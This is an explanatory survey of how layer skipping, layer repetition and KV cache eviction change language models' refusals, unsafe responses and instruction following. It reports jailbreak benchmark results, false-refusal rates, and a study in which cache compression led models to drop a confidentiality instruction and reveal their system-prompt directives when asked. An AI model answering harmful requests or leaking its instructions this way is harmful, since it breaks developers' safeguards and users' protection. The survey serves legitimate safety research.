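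### Refusals on seven tests

Li and Harris tested whether the two systems still refused harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe response and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. The last column shows SafeDepth, their remedy. All four models use Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Original | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
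| *Unsafe responses* | | | | |
| WildJailbreak | 8.33 | 41.67 | 31.25 | 30.21 |
| HarmBench | 3.77 | 11.95 | 11.95 | 5.72 |
| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | 9.00 | 55.44 | 45.56 | 25.25 |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50 | 41.00 | 34.50 | 21.00 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.32 | 1.60 | 2.24 | 0.92 |
| *False refusals* | | | | |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 21.88 | 5.47 | 7.81 | 8.59 |
| XSTest | 4.40 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 4.00 |

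The largest increases came on WildJailbreak and the two other tests that use requests worded to get past refusals. On StrongREJECT, all four models gave unsafe responses to fewer than 3% of requests, so a team that ran only that test would have missed most of the change. Accuracy scores also gave little indication of it. In the same study, FlexiDepth scored 65.5% on MMLU, compared with 67.0% for the original model, and 65.7% on GSM8K, compared with 70.4%.

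FlexiDepth refused fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests than the original model did, but more of XSTest's, so the models did not simply become more compliant.

The contrast was even sharper with another system, Router-Tuning, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Router-Tuning skipped whole blocks, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.7% to 72.0%, but unsafe responses on HarmBench rose from 4.4% to 81.1%. Other capability scores did fall, including MMLU accuracy, which dropped from 73.6% to 55.5%.

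Skipping also failed to save computation on WildJailbreak. The original model's responses averaged 123 tokens and FlexiDepth's averaged 358, so FlexiDepth did 78% more matrix computation per response. DiffSkip got stuck repeating itself in 92% of its WildJailbreak responses and 95% of its GSM8K answers. The accuracy score doesn't penalize repetition, and DiffSkip still solved 63% of the math problems. At least 58% of its GSM8K answers must therefore have been both correct and repetitive.

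### Restoring computation during prefill or decoding

To find out when skipping does damage, Li and Harris forced FlexiDepth to run every block its router would have skipped during prefill, decoding or both. The table again gives percentages, with the original model for comparison.

| Blocks restored | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, HarmBench | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
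| None | 41.67 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 12.0 |
| Prefill only | 9.6 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 27.6 |
| Decoding only | 36.4 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Both | 7.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Original model | 8.33 | 3.77 | 0.32 | 4.4 |

Restoring prefill brought the rate of unsafe responses most of the way back to its original level, while restoring decoding alone did little. This may be because prefill produces the keys and values that the whole answer depends on, as well as the state from which the model picks its first token. Li and Harris cite Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. If so, skipping layers during prefill may often determine whether the model will refuse, before decoding begins.

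But restoring prefill alone more than doubled false refusals on XSTest, to 27.6%. Some of the drop in unsafe responses may therefore come from the model refusing more requests in general. With both phases restored, unsafe responses stayed low and false refusals fell to 7.2%, so full computation during decoding helped the model answer harmless requests.

The WildJailbreak rows probably don't all cover the same requests. A rate of 41.67% fits 40 of 96 requests, while 9.6%, 36.4% and 7.6% are possible with 250 requests but not with 96. Comparing prefill with decoding is therefore more reliable than comparing either with the first row.

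### Why running more layers is not always safer

Li and Harris also restored one layer at a time. Before restoration, FlexiDepth's rate of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak in this test was 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during prefill lowered it to 21.9%, but restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. Restoring layer 18 during decoding also had no effect. Li and Harris report that restoring some layers made unsafe responses more common.

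Running an extra layer can do harm because the later routers and adapters were trained on states that the skipping model produced. Restoring a block gives them a different state, which can also change which blocks the routers skip next. The restored block might also push the model toward answering, while another block that would normally counteract that push is still skipped.

The evidence for differences between particular layers is limited. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 requests, in which case the fall from 50.0% to 21.9% would be nine responses. Li and Harris describe the interventions as equal in size, but restoring a layer adds computation only for tokens that had skipped it. Luo and colleagues found that FlexiDepth used the final layers more often than the middle ones, so restoring layer 32 may have changed relatively little.

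### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model can fail to refuse a request even when its internal state contains the information that the request is harmful. To look for this information, Li and Harris trained a *linear probe* at each layer on the state of the prompt's last token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's state. On unseen prompts, the layer 16 probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. FlexiDepth never skips the first 16 layers during prefill, so its skipping can't remove information already present there.

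The later layers still affected the response. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe classified the state at layer 20 as harmful, but the model gave a harmful answer. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report when layer 21 ran and wrote it when layer 21 was skipped, although the probe had clearly classified the request as harmful at layer 16. Such reversals were uncommon. Skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged. Running a layer that had been skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

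Li and Harris also copied the layer-16 state at the last prompt token from a harmful request into a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws. The model first said that it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined how developers could make the repairs. A random vector of the same length did not have this effect. In this single example, the copied state seems to have carried a tendency to refuse without replacing the task.

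Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, support the distinction with evidence from models that skip no layers. They compared the models' states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting added after the request. Harmful requests that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests at the first position but other accepted requests at the second. *HARC* (2026) also reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

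Zhao and colleagues tested whether the difference affects behavior by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm, while adding a vector to the models' internal states. A vector associated with harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but one associated with refusal generally didn't.

Li and Harris took their probe's readings at the position where Zhao and colleagues found that states reflect the coming refusal more than the harm, so the probe may have picked up both refusal and harm. It can't have detected only refusal, because the model answered 62 harmful prompts that the probe flagged.

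### Separating skipping from the trained parts

FlexiDepth lets tokens skip parts of some blocks, adds adapters with their own outputs, and uses a gate that weakens the feed-forward parts that still run. Forcing all blocks to run removes both the skipping and the adapters. Unsafe responses then fell to 7.6%, close to the original rate, so most of the increase must come from the skipped paths, and any remaining effect of the gate is probably small.

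The experiment can't show whether the missing blocks or the adapters caused the damage. The adapters learned to predict text in general instruction-following dialogues, so they might have learned to favor helpful answers over refusals. When Li and Harris removed the adapters from SafeDepth, unsafe responses on WildJailbreak rose to 39.2%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66.6% to 4.0%, so the model was too badly damaged for a clean comparison. A better test might replace each adapter with a constant, as in mean ablation. Another could keep the adapters and choose the skipped tokens at random, to isolate the router's effect.

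AVERT offers a cleaner comparison for instruction following, because its users can set the share of layers to run without retraining it. It also trains low-rank additions to the weights, so it isn't strictly a frozen model. With every layer forced to run, it satisfied all the checkable instructions in 36.2% of prompts, compared with 32.5% for a model fine-tuned without routers. Skipping can't explain that gain, which must come from differences in training. The effect of skipping appears when the same trained parts run fewer layers. Across five training runs, Zheng and colleagues got these averages:

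| Target share of layers | Prompts with all instructions followed | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 42.4% |
| 70% | 27.8% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 9.4% | 2.1% |

Adapters replace more blocks at the lower settings, so even this doesn't separate their effect from that of skipping. AVERT always runs the full model during prefill, which Li and Harris's results suggest might protect refusals but also cause more false refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested answer quality, math and instruction following, but not refusals.

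### SafeDepth's remedy

Li and Harris built SafeDepth to learn which computation refusals depend on. It can skip any of the 32 layers. Its router takes into account the token's state, the layer number and whether the model is in prefill or decoding. Training has three stages:

1. Each adapter learns to imitate the output of the full block it will replace.
2. The router and adapters train together on Tulu-v2. They learn to predict its text, match the full model's probabilities and run fewer blocks.
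3. The router alone learns from complete responses. If a response is unsafe, a search reverses the router's choices at one layer for all prompt tokens and generates the response again. If that makes it safe, the search tries individual tokens at that layer. The router then learns to prefer the changes that worked, whether they ran an extra block or skipped one.

The third stage also includes harmless requests, so that the router doesn't learn to refuse everything. SafeDepth's false refusal rate on XSTest was 4.0%, compared with 15.2% without the third stage and 12.0% for FlexiDepth. On WildJailbreak, 30.2% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 46.8% without the third stage. The adapters stayed fixed during that stage, so the improvement is evidence that the choice of skipped blocks alone affects refusals. The size of the WildJailbreak improvement is uncertain, because the two percentages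 again seem to be based on different numbers of requests.

SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth on all five tests of harmful requests, but it didn't restore the original model's behavior. Its rate of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak was more than three times the original's. It scored 58.8% on MMLU, 8 points below the original and 7 below FlexiDepth. It used 30% less matrix computation than the original on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 66.6% compared with the original's 70.4%, but 35% more on WildJailbreak, because its responses there were about twice as long.

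SafeDepth needed to preserve keys and values. Without them, its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.8%, unsafe responses on WildJailbreak rose to 68.8% and false refusals on XSTest rose to 66.0%. The model had largely lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. AVERT stores no keys or values for skipped tokens and still works at moderate settings, perhaps because it keeps the entire prompt in the cache and trains with the skipped tokens' entries missing.

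### Pruning that protects channels used for harmful requests

A second remedy works on parts of layers. *Probe pruning* runs a small sample of the input a few layers ahead, estimates which channels matter for that input, and leaves out the rest. A channel here is one of the numbers that enter the last matrix of an attention or feed-forward part. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for harmful input. Its method records how active each channel is on harmful and harmless prompts. If a new input's activity looks more like the harmful record, the method keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels, then chooses the others to keep by ordinary importance.

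With 30% of channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of WildJailbreak prompts under this method, 38% under ordinary probe pruning and 32% under random pruning. Patel and colleagues report the gain over ordinary probe pruning as a 50% improvement, which is 19 percentage points. For Gemma-3-12B-IT, the relative improvement was only 13%.

The method also made the model more accurate in choosing which prompts to refuse, rather than just making refusals more common. Accuracy was 74% at the same pruning level, compared with 62% for ordinary probe pruning according to the paper's table, or 57.5% according to its text. Patel and colleagues score the unpruned model as perfectly accurate on this measure, so these figures don't show how well the unpruned model chose.

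The check relies on the model's internal response to harmful input, which can persist even when the model fails to refuse. The choice of channels relies on a weaker assumption, that the channels most active on harmful prompts include the ones that produce refusals, though some may only represent the harm.

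## Running the same layers more than once

Skipping layers saves computation, while repeating them uses more in the hope of making the model more capable. In mid-2024, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B that ran seven of its middle layers twice took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The blogger David Noel Ng made this version without training it or changing any weights. He later explained the method in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026) and applied it to the newer Qwen3.5-27B in a follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*.

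### How Ng chose the layers

Ng found the layers by trial and error. For every possible block of consecutive layers, Ng built a model that ran the block twice and the other layers once. Each model answered a few hard math questions and a few questions from EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges emotions in social situations. Ng kept the block with the best results.

The leaderboard used six other tests, none of which influenced the choice, so first place was evidence that the gain carried over to new tasks. One of the six, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions. But a model can rank first overall and still do worse than before on one of the tests.

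Ng's explanation is that early layers convert text into an internal format, middle layers reason in that format, and late layers convert the result back into text. A middle block's output would then resemble its input closely enough to pass through the block again. To support this, Ng compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal states for a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. The English and Chinese versions of the same text had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for different texts in the same language. This result fits the explanation, but the comparison used only four texts and measured cosine similarity, which is an unreliable guide to how later layers respond.

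Ng also proposed that middle layers form circuits that must run as a unit, because repeating a single layer of Qwen2-72B almost never helped. The newer results weaken this idea. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating layer 33 alone raised the emotion score by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as much as the 0.101 gained by repeating a block of eight layers.

### Replications and failures

In *LLM Circuit Finder*, a programmer known as xlayn repeated three layers in each of two other models. Reasoning scores rose by 17% in Qwen2.5-32B, and Devstral-24B's score on a logical deduction test rose from 0.22 to 0.76. Guessing among five options would score 0.20, so the unmodified Devstral's low score may have had a simpler cause than poor reasoning, such as giving answers in the wrong format.

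In *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026), the effect of repeating layers depended heavily on the test. Repeating three early layers of Mistral-7B raised its accuracy on a small reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, which is consistent with 5 and 12 right answers out of 17. On a broader set of 250 questions, repetition lowered the model's accuracy from 52.8% to 47.2%.

On those 250 questions, four models with 3 billion weights or fewer improved by 0.4 to 10.0 points, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.6. Panuganti concludes that repetition helps small models and harms larger ones. The evidence for a size limit is weak, because 0.4 points is one question and 1.6 points is four. Panuganti suggests that repetition may disrupt instruction following and formatting in larger models, but did not test either separately.

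### Smaller steps through the same layers

Chen and colleagues explain why plain repetition can fail and propose an alternative. Let g(x) be the output of a *window* of consecutive layers when its input is x. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so

g(x) = x + F(x)

where F(x) is everything that the window adds.

This has the same form as a step in Euler's method, a standard way to solve differential equations approximately. If x is a position and F(x) is the velocity there, moving at that velocity for a time h leads to x + h × F(x). Running the window once takes one step with h = 1. Running it K times takes K full steps and reaches time K, but the later layers were trained to work with the state at time 1.

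Chen and colleagues instead take K steps of size 1/K:

x_next = x + F(x)/K

The total time is still 1, but the model recomputes the velocity between steps. Suppose the state is a single number, x = 8, and F(x) = 0.5x. One ordinary pass gives 8 + 4 = 12. A second full pass gives 12 + 6 = 18. Two half steps give 8 + 2 = 10 and then 10 + 2.5 = 12.5.

| Passes (K) | Full steps | Steps of size 1/K |
|---|---|---|
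| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 12.8 |
| Very many | Grows without limit | 13.2 |

Chen and colleagues' preferred version also mixes this result with the ordinary output. An equal mix of 12 and 12.5 gives 12.25, which is closer still to what the later layers normally receive.

This argument explains why small steps do less harm than full ones, but not why they should improve the model. Small steps approach 13.2, the exact solution of the differential equation, but the later layers learned to use 12, so a more accurate solution is further from the value they learned to use. If accuracy caused the gains, more accurate solvers should help more. Chen and colleagues tried three on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and their average scores across 16 tests were 0.65 to 0.92 percentage points below that of simple half steps.

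Their own illustration supports the same conclusion. They trained a tiny network whose error was 0.015 in a normal single pass, 0.36 with two half steps and 2.88 with two full steps. The half steps avoided most of the added error but still did worse than the single pass.

Extra passes also create extra keys and values for the same token. Chen and colleagues discard these, then run the window once more to store a single set. They compute that set from the state either before or after the loop. Storing no keys and values for the repeated layers cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy by 8.86 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and by 23.40 points on a coding test.

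### Gains, losses and the size of the window

With the keys and values in place, looping four middle layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 57.14% to 59.79%, which Chen and colleagues report as a gain of 2.64 points. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 2.01 points. Across 45 combinations of model and test, 27 scores rose by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by at most 0.3 and 6 fell by more than 0.3. Most of the losses were in small models, such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which lost 1.36 points on MMLU-Pro.

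Window size mattered a great deal. The table shows the change in Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on 16 tests after two half steps.

| Layers in the window | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

This is likely because the second half step starts from a state halfway between the window's input and its output. With a four-layer window, that state is probably close to what the window's first layer normally receives. But when the window is the whole network, the first layer receives a blend of the original embedding and the final state, an input it never received in training.

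The number of passes mattered too. In one comparison on the same four layers, two full passes gained 0.51 points, almost as much as two half steps did. Four full passes lowered the average score of a smaller Qwen model by 10.21 points. Overshooting therefore seems to become serious only beyond two passes, at least with small windows.

### Changing experts between passes

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the model runs a whole window of layers and then repeats it, each router receives a slightly different state on the second pass and may send the token to different experts. If that happens, the second pass doesn't apply the same function as the first, so the step-size argument doesn't hold.

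Chen and colleagues recommend finishing all the passes through one layer before moving to the next, and reusing the experts chosen on the first pass. For Moonlight-16B-A3B, this turned a loss of 1.45 points on the ARC-Challenge science test into a gain of 0.51. However, the comparison seems to have used three passes when repeating a whole window of layers and two when repeating single layers, so fewer passes could explain some of the improvement.

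Other results don't fit the recommendation. On OpenBookQA, another science test, Qwen1.5-MoE gained 1.00 point when the whole window looped and lost 1.40 when each layer looped separately. The largest gain for any mixture-of-experts model, 2.30 points on ARC-Challenge, also came from looping a whole window.

### Averaging the passes, and repeating attention alone

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, limit the drift differently. Their most reliable method averages the state from the ordinary pass with the states from all extra passes so far. For example, if the ordinary pass gives 12 and the first extra pass gives 18, the model continues from 15.

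The researchers first tried plain looping on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with every possible window. Every window did worse than the original model on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but some did better with averaging. For each model, they chose the window that did best on WinoGrande and kept it for five other tests.

Most of the gains were under 1 percentage point. Gemma 2 2B rose from 25.02% to 26.00% on GSM8K math problems but fell from 80.30% to 80.01% on easy science questions. Llama-3-8B gained on some tests and lost on others. As a control, Lys and colleagues replaced the change that looping made with random noise of the same size, which usually did worse. This suggests that the repeated layers contribute something useful, although most of the differences are smaller than the stated margins of error.

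In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated attention layers one at a time in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. A single repeat of a layer from the first tenth of the model raised scores on ten reasoning tasks by an average of 8.8% relative to the original model. Repeating late layers tended to lower scores.

Some of the tasks were very small. Pythia 160M's score rose from 0.25 to 0.34 on one with 86 questions, or about eight more right answers, and from 0.38 to 0.44 on another with 50 questions, or three more. To explain the gains, Eyal and colleagues compared the model's attention before and after the repetition, and found that it shifted in ways that suited each task. But they examined only answers that changed from wrong to right, and the same shifts might have occurred with answers that changed from right to wrong.

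### How choosing layers can inflate the gain

Each of these methods involves choosing among many candidates, and the best score is often partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues say they did not tune their main results for individual tests, but their appendix describes a search over window position, window size, number of passes, type of step and cache setting. The search covered about 720 configurations across the 45 combinations of model and test, or 16 for each.

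Qwen3-4B-Instruct's reported gain of 2.01 points on GPQA fits a rise from 151 to 160 right answers out of 448. For a rough estimate of what chance could produce, suppose that no configuration really helps, but each switches 10% of the answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely. The net change would typically be about 7 questions, or 1.5 points, up or down. On average, the best of 16 independent configurations would gain about 2.6 points, more than the reported gain. Real configurations resemble each other, so the gain from chance would probably be smaller.

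MMLU-Pro has more than 10,000 questions, so chance matters much less. Under the same assumptions, chance would produce a gain of only about half a point, far too little to explain the measured gain of 2.64. But the measured gain depends on the settings, and falls to 1.00 point when the stored keys and values come from the state after the loop instead of before it.

Chen and colleagues guarded against lucky choices by checking promising windows on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. One window raised Qwen3-0.6B-Base's average on the 16 search tests by 1.33 points but lowered its MMLU score by 1.21. Another raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average by 0.92 and lowered its MMLU score by 1.38. The researchers excluded both from their main results. Excluding them makes the remaining results more credible, but it also made MMLU part of the selection, so MMLU was no longer an independent test.

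Their best evidence comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, for which they fixed the window before scoring any test. Eight accuracy scores rose by 0.19 to 1.14 points. Some selection remains even here, because from a suite of 19 tests, the detailed results omit every test on which neither of two looping methods improved the score.

Ng's best gain shrank by almost half on new questions. The search on Qwen3.5-27B used 16 math questions and 16 emotion scenarios, and the best candidate's two scores rose by a combined 0.24. Ng then tested 397 leading candidates on 120 math questions and 139 scenarios, and the best combined gain on the resulting shortlist was 0.13. The new math questions were a different mix, which may account for part of the drop. The winners' scores may still be somewhat too high, because Ng used the same larger sets both to pick the winners and to score them.

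The small sets also missed good candidates. In Ng's search, repeating a single layer never raised the emotion score by more than 0.013, but repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095 on the larger set. Either the search's 16 scenarios were too few to measure the effect, or the original model's score was not comparable between the two runs.

The studies also found the useful layers in different places. Ng, Lys and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues mostly found them near the middle of the model, Eyal and colleagues at the start, and Panuganti both 10–25% of the way through and near the end. The models and methods differ, so all of these findings could be right. Searches among many noisy scores would also tend to select different layers.

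### What a higher score shows about preservation

A higher test score is a change in behavior. If a model gains 2.64 points, at least 2.64% of its answers changed from wrong to right. The total number of changed answers is higher if any also went from right to wrong, as some usually do when accuracy barely moves.

Looping can also raise accuracy in some subjects while lowering it in others. In one test of Qwen3-4B-Base, Chen and colleagues found that average MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, from 73.01% to 72.90%. College physics rose by 5.88 points and high school mathematics by 5.56, so accuracy must have fallen in other subjects. Individual subjects have few questions, and the physics gain amounts to about six more correct answers, so these figures don't establish that looping favors physics.

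None of these studies counted answer flips or measured refusals or calibration. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing honesty by using TruthfulQA, where a model must choose a true statement over common misconceptions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's score rose from 34.15% to 34.64%, or about four more right answers. The test measures whether a model can recognize the truth, not whether it admits uncertainty or avoids deceiving a user.

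Chen and colleagues also measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity fell from 7.30 to 7.01 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 4.12 to 4.11 for the 30-billion-weight model. These results are good evidence that the chosen loops didn't damage basic word prediction.

Repeating layers could make a model refuse more or less often, and the missing tests are not evidence that it makes a model less safe. FlexiDepth increased unsafe responses, but it skips computation and adds trained adapters, and repetition does neither. The multiple-choice tests already produce much of the data needed to study calibration, because the software computes a probability for each option. Researchers could save those probabilities for the original and looped models to check whether the looped model's confidence still matches its accuracy and which answers changed.

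## Dropping earlier tokens from the attention cache

*Cache eviction* deletes some earlier tokens' keys and values from the KV cache, so later tokens can't attend to them. The *compression ratio* is the share of entries deleted. If a prompt fills a 40 GiB cache, a compression ratio of 0.75 frees 30 GiB.

If the model processes the whole prompt before eviction, the keys and values of the remaining tokens already carry some information from the evicted ones.

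### Rules for choosing tokens

The software can't know which tokens the rest of the text will need, so it follows a simple rule. Five common methods use these:

- *StreamingLLM* keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones.
- *H2O* keeps the tokens that have received the most attention from all later tokens.
- *SnapKV* keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt.
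- *TOVA* keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the very last token.
- *K-Norm* keeps the tokens with the shortest key vectors, because short keys tend to receive more attention.

H2O and SnapKV choose separately for each attention head, so a token can survive in one head and disappear from another.

### Attention sinks

The simplest rule is to keep only the most recent tokens, but this can severely degrade a model's performance. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-token cache.

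| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks works almost as well as keeping the original words, so the meaning of these tokens hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens *attention sinks*. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, its weights must still go to some token. Every later token can attend to the first few, so a model can easily learn to use them to absorb this unneeded attention.

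Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and 20% to all the others. The head then adds little to the residual stream. If the software deletes the first token from the cache, the other weights grow fivefold to sum to one again, which makes the head's output about five times as large. When this happens in many heads at once, later layers receive states unlike those in training.

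The 80% figure is realistic, since Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of attention went to the first token in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. That token had the shortest value vector, so the sink lets such a head do almost nothing by default. When they removed the sink, a small change to the prompt, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", altered the model's internal states much more.

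The first token's key is also unusually short, so K-Norm's rule tends to keep the sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the key attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Losing the sinks harms some models more than others. In another test by Xiao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.9 with one and 9.6 with four. Falcon-7B's rose only from 12.1 to 17.9 without the initial tokens.

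With the sinks in place, several models kept a steady perplexity over 4 million tokens, but that doesn't show that they could use all that text. In the book experiment, the cache held less than 2% of the book by the end. Recent text is usually enough to predict the next word, so perplexity is a poor test of whether a model still follows an instruction from the beginning.

### One instruction lost, another followed

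*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction following directly. It applied all five methods to Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, with 541 prompts from a modified version of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check. With StreamingLLM, some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. Llama3 almost always followed instructions about which language to use at low compression, but it soon stopped as compression increased.

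Some instructions may be harder to follow when tokens are missing. However, the ranking of the best-followed kinds of instruction changed sooner in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one. This suggests that instructions also compete for space in the cache.

To study this competition, Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts, which are text that a developer places before every user's message. Each prompt had a confidentiality instruction, which prohibited the model from revealing its instructions, and a *directive*, which set requirements for its answers. They compressed only the system prompt, then sent either an ordinary request, to see whether the model followed the directive, or a plain request to repeat its instructions.

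Leakage here is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the directive and the answer, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the directive. If an answer reproduces 15 words of a 20-word directive in order, leakage is 0.75.

When the confidentiality instruction came first, the models still followed the directive at high compression under most methods, but they soon began to reveal it. A team that tested only ordinary requests would have seen little sign of a problem.

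As compression increased, leakage rose and then fell. To leak the directive, a model must both ignore the confidentiality instruction and retain enough of the directive to repeat it. The invented figures below show how these two conditions produce a peak. Expected leakage is the product of the two middle columns.

| Compression ratio | Chance of ignoring confidentiality | Share of directive it can repeat | Expected leakage |
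|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Leakage is low at 0.9 because the model has lost most of the directive, not because it is keeping the directive secret.

### Eviction bias in a small cache

Suppose a system prompt has 24 tokens. The first 4 are formatting, the next 10 are the confidentiality instruction and the last 10 are the directive. The cache has room for 12. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 and the last 8, so it deletes the entire confidentiality instruction but only 2 tokens of the directive. Chen and colleagues define an instruction's *keep rate* as the share of its entries that remain in the cache, and *eviction bias* as the tendency to delete more of one instruction than another.

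| Method | Order | Keep rate, confidentiality | Keep rate, directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Confidentiality first | 0% | 80% |
| StreamingLLM | Directive first | 80% | 0% |
| StreamingLLM with 3 protected tokens | Confidentiality first | 30% | 50% |
| Fair StreamingLLM | Either | 40% | 40% |

The last two rows show repairs, which the next part explains. All four rows have the same compression ratio of 0.5.

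In the real models, StreamingLLM and SnapKV had the strongest bias toward the later instruction and were the most likely to leak. SnapKV's bias probably arises because the tokens it uses to select what to keep belong to the later instruction. H2O was also biased toward the later instruction, perhaps because tokens attend mostly to their neighbors. TOVA tended to favor the confidentiality instruction whether it came first or second, which Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute to that instruction's commanding tone.

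Putting the directive first made the models stop following it much sooner. The results depended on both the method and the model, though, and didn't simply reverse.

Keeping an equal share of tokens from each instruction is not enough to preserve behavior. K-Norm had the least bias, but models using it followed directives badly and leaked a lot, apparently because it kept the wrong tokens within each instruction.

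### Protected tokens and fair eviction

Chen and colleagues tested two repairs. In the first, called *whitelisting*, an engineer marks tokens that must stay in the cache, and the usual rule selects which other tokens fill the remaining space. They protected the words that forbid disclosure and specify what to say instead.

The second, *fair eviction*, gives each instruction space in proportion to its length. If instructions X and Y have n_X and n_Y tokens, and the cache keeps b_X and b_Y of them, then

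b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

The usual rule then chooses tokens within each instruction. In the small example, 8 places remain after the formatting tokens, so each instruction gets 4.

The researchers scored each repair by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the fall in leakage, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.22 could mean that leakage fell by 0.44 while accuracy stayed the same. The table gives average scores for compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7.

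| Method | Llama3, whitelisting | Qwen2.5, whitelisting | Llama3, fair | Qwen2.5, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SnapKV | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TOVA | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| H2O | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| K-Norm | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

StreamingLLM gained the most from fair eviction, and several of the other gains are too small to distinguish from zero. StreamingLLM also provides the clearest evidence that biased eviction does harm, because fair eviction changes only how it divides the cache space. For SnapKV, H2O and TOVA, the fair version also leaves out attention between different instructions, which could explain part of their improvement.

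Fair eviction helped more when the confidentiality instruction came before the directive. At each of ten compression ratios, Chen and colleagues looked for settings of StreamingLLM that no other setting beat on both accuracy and leakage. With the confidentiality instruction first, fair eviction met this standard at seven ratios and ordinary eviction at two. With the directive first, fair eviction met it at eight and ordinary eviction at seven.

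Both repairs add little computation. Whitelisting slowed H2O's compression step more than fair eviction did, but the delays were only milliseconds, and decoding times stayed within 7% of each other. The larger drawback is that someone has to choose the protected tokens or mark where each instruction begins and ends by hand. Above a compression ratio of 0.7, the protected tokens no longer fit in the cache. Fair eviction also treats all instructions as equally important, which a safety rule and a formatting preference often are not.

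In these experiments, Chen and colleagues compressed a fixed system prompt once, in advance. They did not test eviction during decoding, where the instructions are harder to separate. In another test, with prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the models leaked heavily even with the full cache, so compression couldn't have caused the leakage.

### Mixed effects on refusals

Refusals come from training, so eviction can't delete them the way it deletes an instruction in the prompt. But it can remove information the model needs to recognize a request as harmful or to answer it.

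*When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models with about 7 billion weights each on 50 harmful requests, worded in several ways meant to get past refusals. Compression often made the models safer. One reason the paper gives is that eviction discarded the harmful part of the request, leaving the model too little to answer. Eviction could remove part of a harmless request in the same way, so this gain in safety doesn't reflect better judgment.

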